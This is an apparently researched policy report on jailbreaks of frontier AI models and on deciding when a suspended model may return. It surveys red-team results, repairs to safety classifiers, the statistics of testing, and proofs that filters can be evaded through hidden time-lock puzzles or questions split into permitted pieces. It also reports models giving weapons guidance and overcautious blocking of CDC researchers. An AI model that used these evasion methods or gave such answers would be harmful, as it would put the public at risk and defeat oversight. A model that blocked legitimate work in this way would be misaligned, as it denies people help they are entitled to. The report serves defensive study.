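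In 2026, the California nonprofit FAR.AI got a very different result with an automated attack tool, which generates more than a thousand versions of a set of forbidden requests, including some about chemical and biological weapons. The tool found 448 jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, but none for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Rohin Shah, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the count was not a full assessment of Gemini. FAR.AI cautions that the models it failed to break may still be vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks.

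SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs a simpler test of whether a model refuses the requests it should. Its test set contains harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% but answered fewer of the harmless prompts (95.3%, compared with 99% for Sol).

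UK AISI has also seen models answer some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. An order that covered only jailbreaks would miss these answers, even though they are the easiest for an attacker to get.

The Wall Street Journal investigated what real users had obtained from chatbots. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the investigation, reports that people had asked how to make pathogens airborne and how to develop a vaccine-resistant measles virus. In several cases the models gave step-by-step instructions that an average secondary-school pupil could supposedly follow. One user obtained detailed guidance on making the poison ricin and then expressed a wish to kill their parents.

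These cases matter because they involved real people, some of whom may have meant harm. But they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar requests the models refused. According to the same investigation, Claude had blocked the CDC's outbreak researchers because it refused questions containing the word "pathogen". That safeguard would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only successful attacks.

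### Why the results differ

GAO obtained an attack plan from Claude and another from ChatGPT, while FAR.AI's tool found no jailbreak for either company's models. Both results can be right, and topic probably explains much of the difference. Developers concentrate their strongest classifiers on CBRN weapons and, more recently, on hacking, so there may be little more than the model's training to refuse to stop it from giving a plan involving conventional explosives. UK AISI's times of ten minutes and five hours on a single model show how much protection can vary by topic.

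The attackers also used different methods. FAR.AI's tool produced many versions of fixed requests, whereas GAO's staff and Cisco's researchers could adapt to the model's replies. A model can refuse many rewordings of a blunt request and still comply when a conversation leads up to it gradually, through messages that each look acceptable. UK AISI's experts have inside access and more skill than most attackers, which helps explain how they have broken systems that FAR.AI's tool could not.

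Results published under the same product name can refer to different models. GAO tested Claude in the spring, before Fable 5 existed, while FAR.AI's list included Fable 5. Cisco's results ranged from 8% to 88% across 15 models, and some headlines quoted only the higher figure, which was for the worst model. Six months after a test, the developer may have replaced the safeguards that were tested, or replaced the model with one that has weaker safeguards.

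Test results for the same model and topic can differ depending on how responses are graded. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts. SecureBio found that it refused 82.9% of the prompts it should have refused, even though SecureBio tested it with additional safeguards and OpenAI tested the model alone. The two sets of prompts were different, and OpenAI counted responses that were safe under its own policies, while SecureBio counted refusals. Some answers that SecureBio counted as failures may have been harmless, since it noted when testing the earlier model that such answers vary in risk.

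A company could accurately quote FAR.AI to argue for putting its model back online, and an official could accurately quote GAO to argue for keeping it offline. To prevent this, an order would have to specify the topic, the attackers, the model version and the grading method before testing began.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers agree on all of that, make 3,000 attempts, and fail every time. If each attempt is independent and has the same probability *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about one in a thousand. For any test in which every attempt fails, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

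An attacker can try thousands of times. If the true success rate were at the limit of one in a thousand, someone who made another 3,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So the clean test can't rule out that the next equally determined attacker will get through. Testers would need about three million attempts without a success to lower the limit to one in a million.

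Software can generate 3,000 attempts, but they would hardly be independent. If they were ten techniques, each reworded 300 times, and all the rewordings of a technique succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only ten independent observations. The 95% limit would then be about 26% of techniques instead of 0.1% of attempts, and more rewordings would not lower it. The limit also applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried, so a test using single prompts in English provides no limit for long conversations or other languages.

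If a red team finds no bypass in 3,000 hours, finding one probably takes more than 1,000 hours on average. But if 10,000 members of the public each spent an hour trying, and were as skilled as the team, they could still find up to ten. Most would be much less skilled, but if even one succeeded and posted the method online, others could use it.

Four private red-teaming organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though the company told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI also ran automated attacks, one part of which used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip. It had spent over 700,000 such hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching for universal jailbreaks for the GPT-5.6 family. The Astra system card still states that some universal jailbreaks probably exist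 for any model of this type, and describes the aim as making them slow and laborious to find.

Developers also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a bounty that OpenAI announced in April 2026 for GPT-5.5. The company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to five biological safety questions, with testing from 28 April to 27 July. The jailbreak had to be a single prompt that worked in a new conversation without triggering moderation, and the bounty covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. An unclaimed prize would be encouraging evidence that Codex resists single-prompt jailbreaks, but it would show little about the slow steering that Cisco used, or about ChatGPT on the web.

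Two teams that each find some bypasses can reveal more about what remains than one team that finds none. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many of a second catch are already marked. Suppose one red team finds 20 bypasses and another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The first team had found a third of the second team's bypasses, so it had probably found about a third of all of them:

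*N* = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Together, the teams have found 30 different bypasses, so about 30 more remain. If the developer fixed all 30 known bypasses, it would satisfy a rule that no known bypass may remain, but about half of the original bypasses would still work.

The estimate depends on three assumptions that are hard to meet in red-teaming. The teams have to work independently, without reading the same forums or using the same tools. Every bypass has to be about equally easy to find. Some are much easier, and both teams will tend to find those, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If one team uses automated tools and the other uses conversation, they may find different kinds of bypass, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The number of bypasses also has to stay fixed, so the developer can't change the safeguards between the two tests.

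The teams would also need to agree on when two bypasses are the same. The total is practically unlimited if every rewording counts separately, but it may be a dozen if all forms of gradual steering count as one. With only five matches, the estimate also depends a good deal on luck. Three matches would have given 100, and eight about 38. The method is better at showing that many bypasses probably remain than at showing that none do.

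UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, suggests a more practical use for such numbers. A developer could estimate the effort needed to beat its safeguards, then feed the result into a model of how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. The model produces an estimated level of risk, which a developer or regulator can compare with a limit set in advance. This estimate is only as good as the guesses about how many attackers there are and how easily they give up, which no red team can measure. It also goes out of date as people discover new bypasses, so UK AISI wants developers to keep testing after release, for instance through a permanent bounty, and to strengthen the safeguards or change how they offer the model if the risk rises above the limit.

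## Closing a bypass once it is found

A developer has to hear about a bypass before repairing it, and people who find bypasses often have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report CBRN jailbreaks, researchers must be accepted into a company's bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

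Barton-Cooper and Gleave repeat a warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting such risks because the record could help someone sue them later. An order that kept a model offline until its developer had closed every known bypass would give developers another reason to avoid reading reports of new ones.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a developer can usually find a fix once it takes up a report. They propose an independent organisation that would receive reports and publish how long fixes take for each model.

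### The steps of a repair

Engineers first reproduce the finding by running the reported prompts on the live system many times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on each run. They also trace which safeguards failed, because the right repair depends on where the failure was. After UK AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in 2025, OpenAI fixed some by changing the product's engineering, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further.

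The engineers then vary the subject, wording or length of the conversation to test how far the bypass generalises. The repair will miss prompts similar to the reported one if they define the problem too narrowly, and will block harmless requests if they define it too broadly.

A report usually contains too few examples to train a classifier, so the developer has to generate variants. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese company Sangfor does this for a safety classifier it sells to businesses. Staff write a description of the new attack and collect at least 30 examples. Language models infer how the attack disguises requests, then apply the same disguise to requests from ten categories of harm and to harmless requests. This produces about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless so that the classifier does not learn to block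 the disguise itself.

Sangfor next runs the current classifier eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the classifier got wrong or classified with low confidence, along with some of the easier ones. It then retrains the classifier from its original starting point on the examples from every repair so far. This takes more computation than adjusting the current version, but a failed repair has no lasting effect, and the classifier continues to train on old attacks.

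That practice matters because training a classifier to catch a new attack can make it worse at catching old ones. Sangfor checks for this with an F1 score, out of 100, which falls both when the classifier misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. A new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates fresh training data, and if it fails twice, staff take over. Because the rule compares each version only with the one before, small losses could add up over many repairs. Over the six repairs that Ming and colleagues report in detail, the score on the first threat fell only from 96.65 after its own repair to 96.24 after the last.

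The developer also has to measure new false positives, both on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests that resemble the attack. A repair can also reduce false positives. Sangfor's original classifier blocked about 67% of the harmless messages in a role-play test, apparently because it treated the format as suspicious. After the repair, it blocked 1.7% of the harmless messages and still caught 97.7% of the harmful ones.

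Finally, the developer deploys the new version and has someone attack it again, preferably people who did not build the repair. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests editing a known jailbreak into many versions and giving one to each red team member, so that the result depends less on one person's luck. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated the whole cycle from May to August 2025, meeting about once a week. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which US and UK government testers get access to the company's systems at several stages of development.

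### The classifier trained after the Amazon report

The repair that ended the June suspension followed these steps, although the public record covers only some of them. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and judged the technique narrow. It then trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the report, and CAISI tested the result.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but does not say how many attempts there were or how much they varied. A classifier that blocked 99% of exact repeats would be much weaker than one that blocked 99% of new variations.

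When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own comparison, so a user who repeated the Amazon technique after the repair might have received much the same list of flaws from a different model. This fallback is reasonable if the aim is to protect abilities that only Fable 5 has, but it would not satisfy an order that the product never give the forbidden answer.

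The new classifier flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before the suspension. Some of the additional false flags were probably unavoidable. The Amazon researchers had asked the model to fix code, which is a common request from programmers, so a classifier that blocks the technique will also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tradeoff was worth it.

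Anthropic reversed part of the repair within three months. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it said the model's cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because they now let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The Amazon researchers had obtained several vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration, so Anthropic was now allowing most of the kind of help that had led to the model being taken offline.

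This was probably the right decision, since defenders need to find flaws and weaker models can find them too. But it means a developer can close a bypass either by blocking the answer or by taking that answer off the forbidden list. A regulator that keeps a list of known bypasses would need to record which the developer did.

### Why 99% is not closure

Suppose a repaired safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

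1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker who spent an afternoon trying would therefore be more likely than not to get an answer. After 300 attempts, the probability rises to about 95%. Even if what got past Anthropic's June repair was harmless, the 1% that still gets through in a CBRN case might be dangerous.

Account bans make repeated attempts harder. If the developer suspends an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker has only about a 5% chance of success with one account and needs 20 accounts for a 63% chance. Someone who needed 30 separate answers would have to make about 3,000 attempts, using up about 600 accounts. Needing that many accounts would stop most individuals if opening one required proof of identity, but perhaps not a criminal group that buys stolen accounts in bulk.

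A strict rule on bans would also punish legitimate users. After the June repair, a programmer whose debugging kept setting off the new classifier could have reached five blocks in a day. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe instead suspends a suspicious account temporarily, warns the user, and bans the account only if the requests continue. Staff review the worst cases and may report the user to the authorities.

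The assumption that attempts are independent could be wrong in a way that helps attackers. A 99% block rate might mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, but it might also mean that one wording in a hundred works every time. Whoever finds that wording can reuse it without setting off any more blocks, so bans will hardly slow them down. They can also post it online, and the next person will succeed on the first attempt.

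Monitoring is the main defence against a wording like that. It may come too late to stop the first answer, but the developer can add the successful prompt to its training data and retrain. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer does this every 24 hours, using jailbreaks from its own logs, the internet and a bounty programme. They also assume that the developer buys jailbreaks on the black market if they are cheap enough for a lone attacker to afford. An attacker could then get only a day's worth of answers from a universal jailbreak before needing another.

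Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak appears and the developer cannot fix it. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices need a long time to turn answers into a weapon. The developer acts in time because it allows itself only one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. These inputs are illustrative. They also warn that the argument fails where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. For example, if a trained scientist needed only one answer, even a repair the next day would be too late.

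### Comparison with software patches

Security agencies have encouraged developers to treat jailbreaks somewhat like software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI broadly welcomed bounty programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that public reporting has made ordinary software more secure. The comparison with software works better for finding jailbreaks than for fixing them.

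An ordinary software flaw is in a specific place in the code. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space that holds 50 characters without checking its length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can exploit to take control. The programmer fixes this by adding a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who reads that line can see, without testing every possible name, that none will cause an overflow at that point.

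Developers can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a single mistake in the model, because its tendency to comply is spread over billions of numbers. Researchers have methods for editing a model directly, but these were designed to correct individual facts. *Patcher* (2026), which deals with hidden triggers planted during training, argues that such methods are often too narrow to repair broad failures of safety training. The developer has to change the system's behaviour by training it on examples, then test it on more examples. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse.

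*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) shows how good a patch can look under these conditions. Its method adds a small trained component to an existing model. Before the patch, known jailbreak methods succeeded on all 100 of the harmful requests sampled, and afterwards on none. But the test covered only three attack methods, all already public, and zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, a margin of error that the programmer who added the length check does not have.

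Some bypasses of AI products do resemble ordinary software flaws. When UK AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful material avoid moderation, OpenAI could correct the settings and confirm that the material now went through the filter. These are the bypasses a developer can most plausibly close for good. Developers of hosted models can also deliver a repair to every user at once by changing their own servers, while most software companies often wait months for customers to install an update.

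Software companies can also refer to a shared catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw a CVE number, so customers can check whether their version includes the fix. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks and directs people to other reporting channels. A rule that no known bypass may remain would need a similar catalogue, but regulators could not publish full entries for CBRN jailbreaks without revealing them to attackers.

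### Learning from a few examples

Researchers began studying fast repairs because permanent ones had disappointed them. Adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust to it, have defeated most published defences. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that some had been broken within hours of release, and proposed that developers focus on detecting new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

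The tests covered six jailbreak methods and three models. For each method, the defender saw one successful example, and a language model generated up to 1,000 imitations of it. The best of five defences trained an input classifier on these imitations. It cut the success rate of the same methods by an average of 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. Without the imitations, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

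Those results are encouraging about copycats but are weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers chose the altered versions in advance and nobody tried to beat the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repairs work might exploit them. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. In biology this may take an expert, and until then the developer has no example to learn from.

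A year later, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the recognition of new attacks. In their tests, Meta's LlamaGuard, a fixed classifier, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% to 50% of the same requests when disguised, depending on which of three disguises was used. Their own classifier flags requests that look unlike its training data and learns from them. It typically needed two small updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, and it largely kept its accuracy on ordinary requests.

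This approach works only if the attack looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six new threats from Sangfor's customers, its detector did not flag two of them because the harmful requests read like normal traffic. That is worrying for CBRN safeguards, since a careful attacker would try to sound like a working scientist.

At Sangfor, a person first confirms each new threat, which takes about two hours. The rest of the process is automatic. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours in total, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little available text, and passed it to staff.

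These are the company's figures for its own product, but they come from live use, so they are more informative than a laboratory test. They suggest that a developer could close a newly reported technique within a day or two. CBRN repairs would probably take longer, because experts would have to check that the training examples were correctly labelled, and few people can do that for nerve agents. Sangfor's system also handles only single requests and single exchanges. It does not yet stop an attacker who gradually steers a long conversation.

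### What the theorem on filters rules out

Even if developers fix bypasses faster, they may never run out of bypasses to fix. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models will always have bypasses, at least if the only safeguard is a filter that checks prompts faster than the model can process them.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a long calculation. In the classic version, the key is

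*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who does not know the primes has to square *r* over and over, *t* times in a row, and extra computers do not help because each step needs the result of the last. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

An attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out. The filter has much less, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one and must either let both through or block both.

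The result depends on four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Nobody has proved this, but it is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter cannot examine the model's internal workings while in use.
- The model decodes hidden messages of this kind and obeys them.

The last assumption limits the result most. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They have shown that filtering fails for at least one model, but not for every model, so they have not proved that Fable 5 is impossible to protect. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed theoretical. That is a fair reason for caution. Models understand some codes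 and languages that their monitors do not, which is a mild real-life version of the problem.

The theorem no longer applies if a developer breaks one of its other assumptions. The proof assumes that a filter cannot read the model's activations, but Anthropic's probe does. A developer could also run a checker as large as the model, although this would roughly double the cost, and Ball and colleagues ask who would ensure that the checker was safe. The theorem also assumes that the filter lets innocent prompts through. A developer can break that assumption by blocking nearly all of biology, as Anthropic did at the launch of Fable 5, but this makes the model less useful.

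Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But it relies on answers whose harm nobody can detect efficiently by examining them. Weapons instructions are seldom like that, because a person has to be able to read and follow them. An expert reading the same text could usually see what it was for, unless the model had disguised it in a way that only the user knew how to undo.

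### Forbidden answers built from permitted ones

Even a filter that never makes a mistake can be bypassed, because an attacker can ask a series of permitted questions and combine the answers into the one that the developer meant to withhold. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) therefore proposes judging safety by how much all the answers together reveal about the forbidden one, instead of judging each answer separately. A developer can guarantee a limit on this leakage, for example by adding randomness to the model's responses, but a stricter limit makes the permitted answers less useful to everyone.

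*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) adds that the problem can get worse as models improve. Let *L* be the model's average loss on the forbidden answer after it has dealt with the permitted questions. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts something, so a lower number means a better prediction. The probability *R* that the model produces a forbidden answer then satisfies

*R* ≥ *e*^(−*L*)

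If the loss falls from 3 to 1, the guaranteed minimum rises from about 5% to about 37%. A developer that makes its model better at ordinary chemistry may lower this loss without training it on information about weapons. The argument holds only if the permitted material already contains the scattered evidence. The supporting experiments also used artificial facts, so nobody can use these results to calculate a probability for a real weapon.

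This kind of bypass is hard to fix because no single exchange is harmful on its own. The developer can block one of the pieces of information, but then people who need it for other purposes can't get it either. Or the developer can look for the pattern across a user's conversations, but this fails if the user spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

An attacker who splits up a forbidden question still has to know which questions to ask, notice wrong answers and put the pieces together in the right order. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial struggled to spot errors even when they could ask questions openly. The method is therefore more likely to work for trained scientists, who need less help to begin with, though another AI model could increasingly do the splitting and combining for a beginner.

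None of these proofs shows how much effort a bypass takes on a real system. A developer could accept that bypasses will always exist and still try to ensure that each one takes months of expert work, uses up hundreds of verified accounts and stops working the day after someone reports it. Manufacturers similarly rate safes by how long skilled people with good tools need to break in. An AI model's rating would go out of date much faster than a safe's, because attackers can now automate the search for bypasses.

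## Deciding when public access may return

After a developer repairs its safeguards, someone has to decide whether the public may use the model again. Officials made that decision in June 2026 without publishing a standard. A standard could require that no bypass be possible, that no known bypass remain, or that no serious bypass remain. It could also set a minimum amount of effort that a bypass must take, or a limit on the estimated risk of offering the model.

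### Five possible pass marks

| Pass mark | Evidence that would satisfy it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass is possible | A proof that covers every prompt | Nobody can supply the proof, so the model never returns |
| No known bypass remains | A complete list of reported bypasses and a retest of each | Undiscovered bypasses still work, and trivial ones keep the model offline |
| No known universal or severe bypass remains | The same list, with an agreed grade for each bypass and records of a thorough search | Graders underrate a bypass, or nobody has found the worst one |
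| A bypass costs attackers a minimum effort | Timed attacks by skilled testers | Somebody publishes a technique, and the cost drops to minutes |
| Estimated risk is below a limit | Timed attacks, plus estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they persist | The estimates are wrong |

Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could circumvent. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it said it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. Requiring that no jailbreak be possible therefore amounts to a ban, and a government that wants a ban could impose one openly and defend it.

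A regulator can check that no known bypass remains only if it has a list of them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes forbid researchers to reveal their findings without consent, so a developer may know of bypasses that officials don't. The list could also be very long, since research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple public techniques. A developer could count those as hundreds of bypasses or as a handful of techniques, and the choice would affect how long its model stayed offline.

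If the rule covers only serious bypasses, fewer will count, but someone has to grade how serious each one is. Developers now grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and they have a commercial reason to rate them as less serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish the criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and published statistics would include the decision.

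If the standard is a minimum time to bypass the safeguards, nobody has to grade individual bypasses. Testers measure how long they need to get a set number of dangerous answers, and the model passes if they need long enough. Clymer and colleagues suggest comparing this with the time the answers would save an attacker. If a model saves an attacker 300 hours of work, and getting past its safeguards takes 400, the attacker gains nothing by trying. The comparison doesn't work for someone who could never have succeeded without the model, because for that person even 4,000 hours might be worthwhile.

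For the last pass mark, a limit on estimated risk, an official would have to set a figure, such as the maximum expected deaths a year, and few politicians would want to sign one. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes risk thresholds like this, which quantify the likelihood or severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are capability thresholds.

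### Grading a bypass

The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners covers only cybersecurity so far. Anthropic published the latest version within days of Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each grade to be several times as serious as the one below it.

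Two hypothetical bypasses of Fable 5 show how a biology version might work. In the narrow one, a contractor finds after three weeks that an unusual document format gets the model to help with one step in growing one virus. The trick works about once in 20 tries and would save a specialist a few hours, and only the developer has been told. In the universal one, a short text pasted before any biology question gets an answer as good as the unguarded model's, usually on the first try, and someone has posted the text on a public forum.

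The top score for capability gain is 4. If the other criteria use the same range, the two bypasses might score as follows.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Narrow bypass | Universal bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers take attackers further beyond the tools they already have | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more tasks | 0 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models | 1 | 4 |
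| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 2 | 16 |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the highest totals count as critical. Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, so the universal bypass would presumably also be rated CJS-4. The narrow one would be near the bottom of the scale.

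If the rule were that no bypass be possible, either bypass would keep the model offline for good, since fixing it would not prove that there were no others. If the rule were that no known bypass remain, either would keep the model offline only until the developer fixed it. A model with just the narrow bypass would meet the other three pass marks, because that bypass is not serious, cannot supply the series of answers that testers time, and barely changes the estimated risk. A model with the universal bypass would fail all three, because that bypass is critical, takes an attacker a few minutes, and brings the risk close to that of a model with no safeguards.

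Adding up the scores is a questionable way to rank jailbreaks that involve weapons. Suppose a secret technique gives a trained scientist the one answer a project was missing. It might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for ease and 0 for everything else, a total of 5. A popular trick that releases slightly more chemistry detail than a textbook could score 1 for capability gain and 4 for everything else, a total of 13. That ranking may make sense in cybersecurity, where thousands of small attacks add up, but for CBRN weapons the secret technique is worse.

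Anthropic's draft partly allows for this. The total sets a minimum grade, which graders cannot lower but can raise if a single output is dangerous enough, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the bypass combines with others into something worse. A CBRN version would be safer if a high score for capability gain automatically produced a high grade, instead of relying on graders to raise it.

Grades also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw, and a zero there ends the grading at CJS-0. A grade can also rise, since a confidential technique scores zero for discoverability until someone leaks it. A regulator would have to regrade open cases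 after either kind of change.

Capability gain is the hardest criterion to measure. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that safety research should measure uplift directly and rely less on fixed tests and red-teaming. But measuring uplift directly requires trials with people, which can take weeks, so officials deciding whether to restore a suspended model would probably have to use experts' judgement instead.

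The scale is already in use, at least informally. Anthropic's report of no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 relied on tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards by its own staff, two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic published no equivalent grade for the biology safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

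### Estimating risk from attack time

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only attempts that last more than two weeks. UK AISI argues that setting limits on measurements like these would make access decisions more transparent.

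The developer first has experts write requests that represent the steps to building a weapon. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer these requests, in any order, and can submit one answer every five minutes. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unguarded model's. Bans would interrupt the test too often, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their recorded hours. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts. Clymer and colleagues advise against using testers who own shares in the developer. The test produces a curve that relates hours of effort to the number of requests answered.

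The developer then converts effort into risk. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average harm if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*)

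Here *p*₀ is the chance of success with an unguarded model and *p*₁ the chance with a guarded one. An attacker needs *r* answers, can use *Q* answers a day, and spends time *E*(*r*) getting past the safeguards. Under the equation, attackers eventually reach the same chance of success, but later, by which time more of them have given up.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt. Each can use three answers a day and needs all 90 answers to have any chance of success, which is then 5%. With an unguarded model this takes 30 days. If half the novices persist that long, there are 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 successes a year, or one every two years. If the safeguards add a day of work for each answer, the attempt takes 120 days. If only one novice in 20 persists that long, there are 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years.

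The developer would subtract the successes expected without any AI model, multiply by *D*, and compare the result with the limit. But if one novice in five were willing to spend 120 days, there would be a success every five years instead of every 20, even with equally strong safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They concede that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose numbers that err on the side of caution. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when attackers can share a jailbreak. Another is that an AI model affects risk only by saving time. But a developer that is too cautious will keep raising false alarms, which impose needless burdens and may lead people to stop believing it.

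A larger gap, for a model like Fable 5, is that the argument covers only novices. It depends on the claim that the model cannot add significant risk in any other way. Anthropic could not make that claim, because it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It would need a second safety case for teams with money, training and time, and a three-month delay might hardly discourage them.

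Even so, a regulator could use such a case to find exactly where it disagrees with the developer, which a list of bypasses would not reveal. For example, an official might expect 200 attempts a year and the developer only 20. In June, no one identified the specific point of disagreement.

### Arguments for the strict rule

Under the strict rule, the public could not use the model until no known CBRN bypass remained, however minor. The best argument for this rule is the size of the possible harm. If an attack could kill a million people, even a one-in-10,000 annual chance of it means 100 expected deaths a year, and nobody can estimate such a small chance accurately. There are also reports, cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans, and that some former members said they would be willing to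 use chemical or biological weapons.

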